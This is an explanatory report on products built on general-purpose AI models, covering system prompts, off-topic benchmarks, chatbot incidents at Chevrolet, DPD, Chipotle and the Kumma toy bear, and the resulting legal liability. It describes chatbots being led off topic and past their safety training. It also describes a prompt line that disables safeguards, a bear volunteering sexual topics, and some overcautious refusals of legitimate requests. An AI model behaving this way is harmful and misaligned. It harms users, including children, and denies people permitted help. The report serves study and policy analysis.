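# Disclosure and liability when single-purpose products run on general-purpose AI models

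## How a single-purpose product is built on a general-purpose model

Many companies sell software for one job, such as answering a shop's customers or planning a trip, and run it on a general-purpose model, an AI model that is trained to do many kinds of task and that other companies build products on. Such a product usually has abilities that its seller never advertises. A mild example occurred in Google Translate in February 2026, when users of its new Advanced mode typed questions such as "What is your purpose?" and sometimes got an answer instead of a translation, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026). The fault appeared only with certain languages, and users could avoid it by switching back to the older Classic mode.

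A translation tool that also chats does little harm, but a toy or health app that does something outside its advertised function may do more. Such products raise the questions of whether sellers must tell users about the underlying model and who is legally liable when a product does something it wasn't advertised to do.

### The path of one request

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes the example of a recipe app whose user asks for the latest sports news. The request goes first to the product maker's own software, which also handles accounts and the screen. This software may run an input filter, which blocks some requests before they reach the model. It then joins the request to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the maker wrote in advance. In the example, the system prompt is one sentence telling the model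 that it works for a recipe app and gives culinary advice. The software may also add earlier messages, documents from the maker's files and a list of tools the model can call. All of this reaches the model as text. The model generates a reply, an output filter may check it, and the software shows the user whatever passes. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the model politely declines to give sports news and offers a recipe.

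The user sees only the two ends of this path. OpenAI notes that users may not know the maker's instructions exist. (OpenAI calls those instructions "developer" messages and keeps the word "system" for its own, which rank higher. Most other companies say "system prompt" for what the maker writes.)

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source: its own fixed rules first, then its system messages, then the maker's instructions, then the user's, and last, defaults that context alone can override. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example from each end of this ranking. A fixed rule prevents the model from helping a user build a bomb, but the default against abuse can be overridden by a user who wants to be insulted for fun.

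A ranking settles conflicts, but the recipe prompt does not mention sport. OpenAI still wants the model to decline, because an off-topic request goes against the spirit of the maker's instructions. By contrast, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which guides the training of Anthropic's Claude models, says Claude should by default help with tasks that the system prompt neither covers nor excludes. In its example, a customer-service assistant for a software product gets a general coding question and can typically answer it. Coding is closer to software support than sport is to cooking, so the two policies might agree in many cases. But under either policy, when the maker's prompt does not cover a request, a default chosen by another company determines whether the product helps.

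### Restricting a model instead of writing functions

*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes building on a general-purpose model as a change in the developer's role, from implementing capabilities to restricting them. The maker of a conventional app writes each function, combines the functions into an app, and validates the user's input before any function receives it. A general-purpose model already has the functions, so the maker draws out the ones the product needs and tries to shut off the rest.

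They put the idea formally. Let M be the model, C the maker's constraints, T the set of tasks the product is for, and P the probability that an input *a* gets a task *t* done. The maker wants

P_M((a, t) | C) > 0 when t is in T, and P_M((a, t) | C) = 0 when t is not in T.

A conventional program meets the second condition because it has no code for other tasks. A calculator contains no code for writing poems, so no input will produce one. A product built on a model starts with a positive probability of producing nearly any output, so the maker has to use C to push the probability of unwanted outputs towards zero.

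Zhang and colleagues examined the published system prompts of 11,176 apps on AgentBuilder, a platform run by the Chinese company Baidu, and found that 43% set no limits on what the app should do. Adding limits helps. In a controlled trial, one AgentBuilder app carried out 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task before the researchers added explicit constraints, and 3 afterwards. Across four platforms, the reduction ranged from 5.3% to 80%, depending on the platform and the model.

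That spread has to do with how models treat written instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt. The model receives the maker's rules and the user's text together, and it usually favours the rules, but only because of its training. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, ran 596 short, everyday test conversations covering all of OpenAI's Model Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the test does not weight its prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

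Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested scope more closely in *OffTopicEval*. They set up 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, with careful system prompts that listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and gave a stock reply for off-topic requests. They then asked exam questions unrelated to the assistant's job, first plainly and then reworded to look like part of the job.

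| Model | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Developers have released stronger models since, and the best of the models tested already did well. But one model followed the same instructions almost perfectly while another hardly followed them at all, so a maker who switches to a cheaper model may end up with a product that answers more questions outside its purpose, even if the prompt stays the same. Stricter instructions can also make an assistant turn away legitimate questions. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user message, telling the model to go back to its system prompt. On Llama-3.3, this raised refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite,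 it cut the share of legitimate questions that the assistant accepted from 97% to 57%.

By removing free conversation, a maker can limit a product almost as much as if it lacked the code for other tasks. In a test of 199 popular apps, Zhang and colleagues found an IQ test that took every user through ten set questions and an image generator that returned a picture whatever anyone typed. Apps like these rarely did anything outside their category, while topic checks that relied on the model itself were easy to get around in conversation. Fixed designs are safer because they give up most of the flexibility that made the model attractive, which also makes them less useful.

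### Who is involved

Suppose a shop buys a help chat from a software firm, which built it on a large AI company's model. The AI company is the model provider, which develops the model and supplies access to it or to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The software firm is the product maker. The shop is the deployer because it puts the product into use, and its customer is the user. One company can fill several roles, as Google does with Translate.

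American companies use "deployer" more loosely than the EU's AI Act does. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, describes a deployer under the Act as in essence a professional user. The shop fits this description, while the Act calls the software firm a "downstream provider". OpenAI speaks of deploying when it releases its own models, and Askell and colleagues write of a business that "deploys Claude in an app", and that business may well be the product maker. An American company writing about deployers may therefore mean a company that EU law treats as a provider.

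How much the product's maker contributes to the result depends on how it customises the model. Hacker and Holweg arrange the methods on a scale: writing prompts, changing settings such as the randomness of replies, tying answers to a chosen set of documents, fine-tuning (further training on the maker's own data), and finally distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Whatever the method, they regard any output as the joint product of the model provider and whoever customised the model, and most of the legal difficulty arises from these joint contributions.

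### What a seller could disclose

A seller could tell users that the product uses AI, which model it runs on, or what else that model can do. The seller is better placed to give some of this information than the rest.

Any maker knows whether its product uses AI. Model providers also set a minimum standard for disclosure. Askell and colleagues want Claude never to deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks, even when it plays a character with another name. This protects users who think to ask, but it does not require the maker to tell anyone else that the product uses AI.

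Naming the model is a form of component disclosure, which means telling buyers, users or regulators what parts a product contains. The maker knows which model its product uses, but this may change, because platforms such as Coze and Poe let makers choose among models and a maker can switch later. The name is useful to a regulator or a corporate buyer because models differ considerably in how closely they follow the same instructions. A parent choosing a toy would probably learn little from it.

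A worried user would most want to know about the model's latent capabilities, the things it can do that the product does not advertise, but nobody has a full list of them. Makers may not even know which tools they have switched on. Zhang and colleagues found 258 AgentBuilder apps connected to Baidu's map service and judged that 117 of them did not need it, including one that offered divorce counselling. The platform had connected the service by default, and the makers had probably forgotten to remove it.

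OpenAI has committed to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in the products it sells directly to consumers. It encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its models to do the same.

### Behaviour outside the advertised function

Out-of-scope behaviour is anything a product does beyond its advertised function, whether or not a user provoked it. The term excludes errors in performing that function, such as a recipe app giving the wrong oven temperature.

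Much out-of-scope behaviour consists of harmless tasks that users request. In early 2025 the Chinese social network Rednote added a translation feature for Americans arriving from TikTok, and users soon got it to do other tasks. Such use mainly hurts the company, which pays for the computing. But whether a task is harmless depends on the setting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to explain how a clinical research platform's software works. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, the answer may be medically correct and still breach regulatory limits or professional norms.

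A user can also provoke harmful output by disguising a request or arguing the model out of its limits. To do this, the user has to defeat both the product's restrictions and the model provider's safety training. The product's maker may share the blame. Zhang and colleagues confirmed on apps they built that a system prompt with a line such as "do not refuse any user request" can switch off the provider's safeguards, and a maker might write that line simply to make the product more obliging.

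Harmful output is hardest to excuse when nobody sought it, as when a product produces something dangerous in response to an ordinary question or without being asked anything. OpenAI distinguishes between harm caused by following bad instructions and what it calls execution errors, such as giving the wrong medication dose to someone who asked in good faith. When a product unrelated to medicine makes that error, the user had no warning that it might give doses at all.

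### The legal vocabulary

Suppose a user asks the recipe app about a headache, and the app recommends too high a dose of a painkiller. The user takes it and falls ill. A lawyer would consider several ways to seek compensation.

Contract law enforces promises between the parties to an agreement. The user may have accepted the app's terms, and the maker will have accepted the model provider's. Those terms can move the cost from one company to another. For example, Askell and colleagues write that under Anthropic's usage policies, a business that builds on Claude takes responsibility for Claude's appropriate use. But such terms do not generally bind an injured person who never agreed to them, such as a guest who took the dose on the user's advice.

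An injured person can claim negligence without having an agreement with the company, but they must show that it owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and so caused the harm. Misrepresentation concerns false statements that harm someone who reasonably relies on them. The statement might come from the chatbot or be a promise in an advertisement that the app would only talk about food.

Product liability is the body of law on harm from defective products. Depending on the country and the kind of defect, a seller can be liable even if it took care. The claimant must first show that the item is legally a product, which is easy for a toy and harder for a help chat on a website. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it less safe than the law requires. Many American courts require proof that a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost, so it could matter whether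 a product is kept to its purpose by written instructions or by lacking the code to do anything else. If a fixed menu of recipes would have served customers nearly as well as open conversation, the claimant can cite that menu as a safer design.

Failure to warn is liability for not telling users about a danger that the seller knew or should have known about. It connects disclosure to liability, because not disclosing what a model can do may itself be grounds for a claim. Sellers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but should have expected. Published tests of off-topic requests now make it hard for a maker to argue that nobody would ask a recipe app a plain question about medicine. The maker can still argue that a user who went to great lengths to trick the product is responsible for the resulting harm. Much also depends on the product's intended purpose,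 which is the use the maker states in its labels, instructions and advertising, because European law attaches many duties to it.

The division of liability between the maker and the model provider is less settled. Hacker and Holweg make it depend on foreseeability and on what each company designed its part to do. They propose keeping an unmodified copy of the model and running the disputed request on it. If the copy's response is appropriate, the customisation or the setting is probably at fault, and the provider should generally not be liable unless, for instance, it failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations. This test works well enough for the wrong dose, because the same mistake in the unmodified copy shows that the error came with the model. It works less well when the dose is correct for most adults but dangerous for this person. A general assistant may properly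 discuss painkillers, so the copy passes the test, and the maker is held responsible for an ability it did not create and could only partly restrict.

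## Shop chatbots that answered anything, and a test of 199 apps

Pak'nSave, a New Zealand supermarket chain, had a recipe tool called Savey Meal-bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and suggested meals using leftover ingredients customers had at home. In August 2023, some people entered inedible household products, and the Guardian reported that one resulting recipe was for a drink that would give off chlorine gas. Pak'nSave said it was disappointed that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately, and that it would keep adjusting its controls. A notice on the tool already warned that no person reviewed the recipes and that the company did not guarantee they were fit to eat. The Guardian did not report any injuries.

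Pak'nSave had some reason to call this misuse, since people had gone looking for a bad result. But the company could easily have foreseen it, because the tool accepted anything a customer typed. If customers had picked ingredients from a list of groceries, the tool could not have suggested the drink. It is also debatable whether this behaviour was out of scope, since the tool did its advertised job of turning ingredients into a recipe, without any effective check that the ingredients were food.

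### A one-dollar car and a swearing parcel bot

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, noticed the words "Powered by ChatGPT" in its support chat. Fullpath, which sells software to dealerships, had supplied the chatbot. According to The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support*, one person had the chatbot write a Python script and recommended using the chatbot to avoid paying OpenAI $20 a month. Others got it to promote rival carmakers' models. Chris Bakke, a former employee of the social network X, got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealership did not honour the deal, according to *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), from the trade publication CX Foundation.

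Soon afterwards the chatbot began replying that it could only discuss car sales and servicing. Another user then found that a chatbot for Infiniti, Nissan's luxury brand, also answered unrelated questions. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets but does not run the dealership, called the episode "a good reminder of the importance of human intelligence and analysis". The dealership was somewhat embarrassed, but no customer lost anything. The label was a form of component disclosure. Curious visitors could tell from it what else they could try, but it probably meant little to someone who wanted to buy a car.

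DPD, a parcel delivery company, had a similar embarrassment in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a customer who could not easily reach a human, got the company's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. DPD blamed a faulty system update and quickly corrected the chatbot. CX Foundation does not name the supplier or the model. If DPD's explanation is right, an update that customers don't see can suddenly remove a chatbot's limits, and careful testing at launch would not have caught the fault.

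CX Foundation calls the DPD incident jailbreaking, which usually means tricking a model into breaking its rules, but by its own account Beauchamp simply asked. Other chatbots have also gone off topic in response to plain questions. In The Information's *Corporate chatbots gone wild*, a reporter asked the website chatbot of Glean, which makes AI search software, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people. It recommended two to three bottles and gave medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The chatbot of AutoRabit, whose software helps developers manage their code, answered a question about magic mushrooms by recommending a smaller dose for first-time users. Someone could come to harm by acting on advice about drugs, which is unlikely with free Python code.

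The Information also reports that Sierra, a startup whose software ran a chatbot for the clothing company Gap, blamed a user, whom it called a "bad actor", for getting the chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra still apologised to Gap, and so accepted some responsibility towards the company deploying its product.

In February 2026, the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths had a problem with Olive, its assistant for placing orders and arranging deliveries. Olive started talking about its "mother" without any prompting from users. Woolworths said the likely cause was staff trying to make Olive more personable, and it removed that part of the script. Hacker and Holweg's proposed test, which compares a product with an unmodified copy of its model, would probably work well here. The unmodified copy would be unlikely to mention a mother, so the fault would lie with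 whoever wrote the script.

### Amazon's assistant and the Chipotle coding tool

Amazon launched its shopping assistant, Rufus, in its app and on its website in 2024. On 6 March 2026 a user of X advised others to "Use Claude for free through Amazon customer support!" CX Foundation cites this as an example of Rufus answering questions unrelated to shopping. Amazon has said that Claude is one of several models behind Rufus, so the user may have been right about the model, although a screenshot cannot confirm which one answered. Later that month Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, gave CX Foundation another example, which suggests that Amazon had not tightened the limits on what Rufus would answer. CX Foundation quotes no reply from Amazon. The only evident cost was for computing, which Amazon paid.

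The American restaurant chain Chipotle attracted more attention a week later. The first posts showing Pepper, its customer support chatbot, solving programming exercises and writing Python date from 12 and 13 March, according to a project page quoted by the news aggregator Feedbagel. Maksim Soltan, a developer, then built a way for other programs to send requests to Pepper. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, used Soltan's idea to make Pepper the default model in OpenCode, a free coding tool, and released the result in Chipotle's colours as ChipotlAI Max. By 4 June, 824 people had bookmarked the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project began as a joke but had appealed to programmers who could not afford the AI tools they wanted.

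Chipotle soon changed Pepper so that outside programs could no longer use it. By then the project page was asking volunteers to connect outside programs to the chatbots of other large companies, including Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia.

It is harder to establish whether the first screenshots were genuine. Wolfe writes in *This AI Coding Tool Runs on Burritos* that Chipotle initially dismissed the reports as "misinformation", but gives no source for this. One sceptic who tried the support page found a chatbot that seemed too simple to write code, and suspected the screenshots were fake. CX Foundation treated the reports as real and wrote on 24 March that Chipotle had already stopped irrelevant conversations. Its example came from a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, which CX Foundation lists among the sellers of tools for testing such chatbots. Hooda therefore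 had a commercial interest in the story, though his post may have been accurate.

ChipotlAI Max is better evidence than any screenshot, because if Pepper could only take orders, the tool would have been useless and Chipotle would have had little reason to block it. However, Gizmodo does not describe running the tool, and a GitHub bookmark shows interest rather than use. CX Foundation reported a fix in March, but *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted the project page on 5 June as describing Pepper as "still live". Chipotle may have fixed the chat window first and the connection behind it later. Pepper probably did write code by the spring of 2026, but the evidence does not show whether each of the March screenshots was real.

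The sources also do not establish which model Pepper used. Gizmodo and the project page both say it ran on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft. The project page adds "not Claude, not GPT", and Gizmodo contrasts Pepper with newer chatbots that run on ChatGPT. But Amelia is a system for building chatbots, so its name does not identify the model that produced the replies. When Pepper launched in June 2020, it asked for a customer's location, found the nearest restaurant and led the customer through an order, according to Marketing Dive. TechTarget described it as a chatbot with natural language processing that took complaints. Software built only for those jobs cannot write Python. If the coding answers were real, someone must have connected a general-purpose model to Pepper in the six years after its launch. Customers would have had no way to notice the change, because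 Pepper's name and advertised job stayed the same.

### Whether the shop can sue the user

Chipotle had not sued Dezendorf when Gizmodo published its article. The company's terms of use say that users may "not alter or modify" its services, except as reasonably necessary to use them for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aretz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that rerouting Pepper into a coding tool had nothing to do with customer support. Chipotle might therefore have shown that Dezendorf broke the terms, but Lev-Aretz thought it would struggle to prove a loss, because Pepper was open to the public and the project hardly affected Chipotle's costs.

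A claim against someone who only typed a coding question into the chat window would be even weaker, because typing a question does not modify anything. A shop could write a broader rule against off-topic use, but American courts generally ask whether a website gave reasonable notice of its terms and whether the user did something to accept them. A chat window that opens on a public page without mentioning any terms may not meet that test. Even if the terms were binding, one answer costs the shop too little to justify a lawsuit. The terms may be more useful as a defence, since a user who has modified a product may find it harder to blame the company for what happens next.

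*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article from CIO.com, warns of higher bills and of "denial of wallet" attacks, in which someone floods a pay-as-you-go service with requests to run up its owner's costs. CX Foundation thought Chipotle had risked wasting significant sums. Neither gives a figure for what any company lost, and Lev-Aretz takes the opposite view of Chipotle's costs.

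Some people online also wondered whether ChipotlAI Max broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers. The lawyers Gizmodo interviewed thought this highly unlikely. Joseph DeMarco, who specialises in cybercrime, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password or broken in, and compared the project to taking too many free samples at a supermarket. Lev-Aretz thought Dezendorf's instructions for copying the project were riskier, because inviting others to build similar tools gave evidence of intent and increased the number of companies that might sue. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project was "definitely not legal".

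### Whether a chatbot's offer binds the shop

No court ruled on Bakke's one-dollar car, but ordinary contract law suggests that the dealership was entitled to refuse. It would have needed a better reason than that software made the offer, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a person can form a contract with a company's automated system even if no employee looks at the exchange.

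The dealership's better argument was that nobody could have taken the offer seriously. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advertisement had jokingly offered for seven million loyalty points. A federal court in New York rejected the claim because no reasonable person would have believed the offer. Courts also protect sellers from buyers who knowingly exploit a mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall* (2005), a website had priced laser printers at 66 Singapore dollars instead of 3,854, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to enforce the sales because the buyers had realised the price was wrong.

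These arguments would not help a shop much if its chatbot made a believable offer. Suppose the Watsonville chatbot had offered 10% off the Tahoe. A buyer could reasonably have thought this was an ordinary promotion, and the dealership would have had to argue that the chatbot had no authority to set prices. That argument is easier to make for a chatbot that only answers questions than for one that completes sales, as Pepper did when it launched.

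### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer can also recover money without showing that the chatbot made a contract. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight to her funeral. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim its bereavement discount after the flight, as Business Insider's *'Botshit' is an example of how AI is making customer service worse* (2024) recounts. Air Canada refused the discount because he had not applied before travelling. Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online in British Columbia.

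In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada argued that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

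Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions", words that CX Foundation and many other accounts present as the airline's own argument. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's position and treated the chatbot as just another part of the website.

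The case is less helpful for out-of-scope behaviour, because Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. The chatbot was doing its advertised job and got the answer wrong, and relying on such an answer is plainly reasonable. It is much less clear that someone could reasonably rely on AutoRabit's chatbot for advice about magic mushrooms. AutoRabit could say that nobody visits a software company's website for that, while the injured person could reply that the company let its chatbot give a confident answer under its own name. *Moffatt* does not settle which argument should win and, as a small-claims tribunal decision, does not bind other courts.

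The outcome did not depend on the model inside the chatbot. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and it may not have run on a general-purpose model, since Moffatt used it in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When a chatbot gives a false answer about its owner's business, the customer can win without knowing what software produced the answer.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of banks. It wrote in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) that chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer finance laws as the processes they replace, and that firms may be liable when their chatbots do not. The document, too, mostly concerns chatbots that answer questions about the company's own services.

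### The test of 199 apps

The incidents show that large companies' chatbots can stray from their purpose, but not how often, because people rarely post screenshots of chatbots that stay on topic. Zhang and colleagues measured how often it happens in apps on public marketplaces. They collected details of 807,207 apps on four platforms: OpenAI's GPTs store, ByteDance's Coze, AgentBuilder and Poe. They sorted the apps into 20 categories, such as weather, law and shopping, and selected the 50 most popular on each platform. One disappeared before testing, leaving 199. The selected apps accounted for 47% to 73% of their platforms' users.

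The researchers chose ten tasks for each category. Five came from the sample questions that apps show to new users. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the other five from profiles of real apps, when asked for tasks outside those apps' purpose. The researchers also wrote ten general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year. They gave each app the general questions and tasks from other categories, and had GPT-4o judge whether the app had completed them. Three volunteers checked 300 of these judgments and found 283 correct. Some of the errors involved pictures, because GPT-4o had access only to text and might mistake a description of an image for the image itself.

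Of the 199 apps, 172 answered the general questions. The researchers counted an app as exceeding its purpose if it could do tasks from at least 15 categories, and 144 apps (72.36%) met that standard. These were 49 of the 50 apps from OpenAI's store, 35 of the 50 from Coze, and 60 of the 99 from Poe and AgentBuilder combined.

The threshold of 15 categories is high because the categories overlap, but 72% probably still overstates how many apps did something their makers would mind. Education apps were the largest group on every platform, and students can reasonably expect a homework helper to answer questions about books, law or finance. Most of the tasks were also harmless.

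In a separate test of harmful requests, 17 apps carried out at least one when asked plainly, and 178 (89.45%) did so when the researchers also used known methods of getting around a model's safety training. The researchers tried again when an app refused, and counted it as safe only if it refused three times. This produces a higher failure rate than a single attempt would, but it fairly imitates a persistent user. None of the 17 apps that carried out plain harmful requests came from OpenAI's store, although apps there were the most likely to go beyond their category. An app can therefore answer requests far outside its purpose while the model provider's safety rules still hold.

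Zhang and colleagues also studied failures in a product's main job. They gave six small, openly available models 2,790 pairs of tasks across 28 settings. The tasks in each pair were identical except that one contained misleading material. The misleading version produced wrong results in 24% of cases for the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 36% for the worst, Mistral-7B. In one example, a tool for screening job applicants recommended an unsuitable candidate. An employer who relied on such a tool would be closer to Moffatt's position, because the tool would have failed at the job it was sold for.

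All of these apps came from public marketplaces, where a person can create one by typing a short description. One developer had published 8,530 apps on OpenAI's store. The researchers collected the apps in 2024, and makers have since gained access to much stronger models. The study did not cover companies' internal tools or chatbots on shops' own websites. The researchers argue that anything built the same way will have the same weaknesses, and the incidents at Gap and Glean give this some support. But a large company can pay for its own filters and testing, so the 72% figure is not a reliable estimate for shop chatbots, which no comparable survey has measured.

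The newer tests by Lei and colleagues suggest that some of the problem comes from app makers rather than the models, since the best models of 2025 mostly followed careful instructions and many marketplace apps had no such instructions.

### What keeps a product to its job

Of the published AgentBuilder prompts, 43% set no limits. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of the rest had only weak limits, scoring below 60 out of 100 on their measure.

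Their trial of better prompts was small. They took one prompt without limits, rewrote it along the lines of a well-designed one, and built an app from each version on all four platforms, repeating this five times. The best result was on AgentBuilder, where the new prompt cut the types of out-of-scope task the app would do from 15 to 3, a reduction of 80%. The smallest reduction on any platform was 5.3%. A maker cannot tell from a prompt's wording how well it will work, and has to test it on the model that the product will use.

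The 27 apps that did not answer the general questions included the IQ test and the image generator, whose fixed designs limited them more effectively than any prompt could. Others used topic checks, which are weaker. For example, a Coze app about self-drive tours ignored questions on anything else.

A maker can also limit an app by leaving out tools it does not need. OpenAI's store gave new apps web search and an image generator by default, and its apps did much better than those on the other platforms at image and weather tasks outside their purpose. On Coze and AgentBuilder, no app outside the image category could produce images, because the models there could not generate them. Leaving out tools works whether or not the model follows instructions, but it does not restrict text answers, which can include dangerous errors such as a wrong dose.

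In CX Foundation's article, Jacobs similarly advises companies to enforce limits in the product itself as well as in the prompt. Many companies do this by tying a chatbot to a set of approved answers, but that can take a lot of work. Andrew Moorhouse, a consultant, described a bank whose contact centre had 15,000 internal articles, too many and too poor to use. The bank took 50 of its best customer service staff off their normal work for three months to rewrite the answers.

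Other companies keep a person between the model and the customer. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* reports that many use AI only to help staff look up policies and product information. Bret Taylor, who runs Sierra and chairs OpenAI's board, told a conference that letting an AI agent converse freely "will take your agent in directions you didn't anticipate".

Tight limits can make a chatbot worse at its job. In 2025 the service chatbot of Virgin Money, a British bank, objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin", which is in the bank's name. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that companies might do best to ignore people who use their chatbots for free coding. It gives the example of a customer who has booked a restaurant table for twelve, pastes in seven guests' allergies and diets, and asks which dishes would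 suit everyone. A cap on answer length, which some companies use to control costs, could cut off the reply. The restaurant might then lose the booking to save a little money on computing. If the chatbot answered but got an allergy wrong, the mistake would fall within its advertised job, as the mistake in *Moffatt* did, and the guest could become seriously ill.

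## Kumma, the talking teddy bear

A talking toy may have a three-year-old user, whereas the people who took shop chatbots off topic were mostly adults who knew they were using software. In 2025 the Singapore-based company FoloToy was selling a stuffed bear called Kumma on its website for $99. A box zipped inside the bear held a microphone and speaker and connected to the internet, where a general-purpose model produced the bear's replies. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma, according to Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. FoloToy's website did not claim strong safeguards, while Curio, a rival, told parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects".

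Kumma's advertised function is therefore hard to define. FoloToy sold the toy for conversation, which can cover almost anything. But young children play with teddy bears whether or not the box gives an age, and no parent would expect one to discuss sex in detail. Kumma's doing so was out-of-scope behaviour, even though FoloToy had never promised to prevent it.

### What the testers asked

PIRG bought four toys, but one could not stay connected to the internet. The other three were Kumma, Miko 3 (a small wheeled robot) and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of that name. The researchers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. The toys could answer the same question differently each time, so the results are examples and do not measure how often the toys fail.

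| Toy | Stated ages | What a buyer could learn about the model | Dangerous objects it helped testers find | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | None | GPT-4o by default, with a menu of others | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Discussed explicit sexual topics |
| Grok | 3 to 12 | OpenAI and Perplexity AI, listed in the fine print | Plastic bags | Refused to discuss weapons |
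| Miko 3 | 5 to 10 | Nothing on the packaging or product page | Plastic bags, matches | Could not follow a conversation beyond a few prompts |

Kumma's answers about where to find things came from its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a tester asked where to find knives, the bear suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and advised asking an adult for help. A general assistant could appropriately give an adult the same answer.

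Owners could also choose a different model on a web page. With Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match and added that matches were for grown-ups. Some later news stories also attributed the advice about knives and pills to Mistral, but PIRG's report attributes it to GPT-4o. The published examples use different questions for the two models, so they do not show which was safer.

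### How the replies changed over time

Early in a conversation, Kumma usually gave a little information and then tried to change the subject. When asked what cocaine was, it said it was a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. In longer conversations on GPT-4o, it gradually lost this caution. One tester talked about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and ideas for a date, then mentioned "kink". The bear explained the term, listed several sexual practices and asked which the tester would most like to explore. In other conversations, it raised sexual role-play scenarios that the tester had not mentioned.

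In the most explicit conversation with the bear, a researcher raised several sexual topics and kept asking about them. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. But the bear went further than the questions required, and a child might have started a similar conversation by repeating one word heard from an older sibling.

OpenAI had described this weakness in August 2025, three months before PIRG published its report. It said its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew longer. Miko 3 largely avoided the problem because it usually kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so a user could not lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. A child might find such a toy dull, however. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what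 his favourite colour was, it could not tell him.

### Suspension and a quick return to sale

PIRG published its findings in mid-November 2025. FoloToy first promised to withdraw Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit. OpenAI told PIRG it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. FoloToy resumed sales later that month, after what it described as a full week of review and testing.

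Reports differ on which model the bear used next. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 on FoloToy's menu and inferred that OpenAI had restored the company's access. Neither company answered Landymore's questions. According to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in March 2026, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

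The headline about restored access was probably wrong. OpenAI had an interest in appearing strict, but it also knew better than anyone whether it had reinstated FoloToy's account. Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default when PIRG tested it, but nobody outside FoloToy has confirmed which model it used after returning to sale. FoloToy might have opened an account under another name, or advertised a model it did not use. PIRG also suggested that FoloToy might have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. GPT-5.1 is not one of these, so in that case the menu would have been false.

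### Signing up to build a toy

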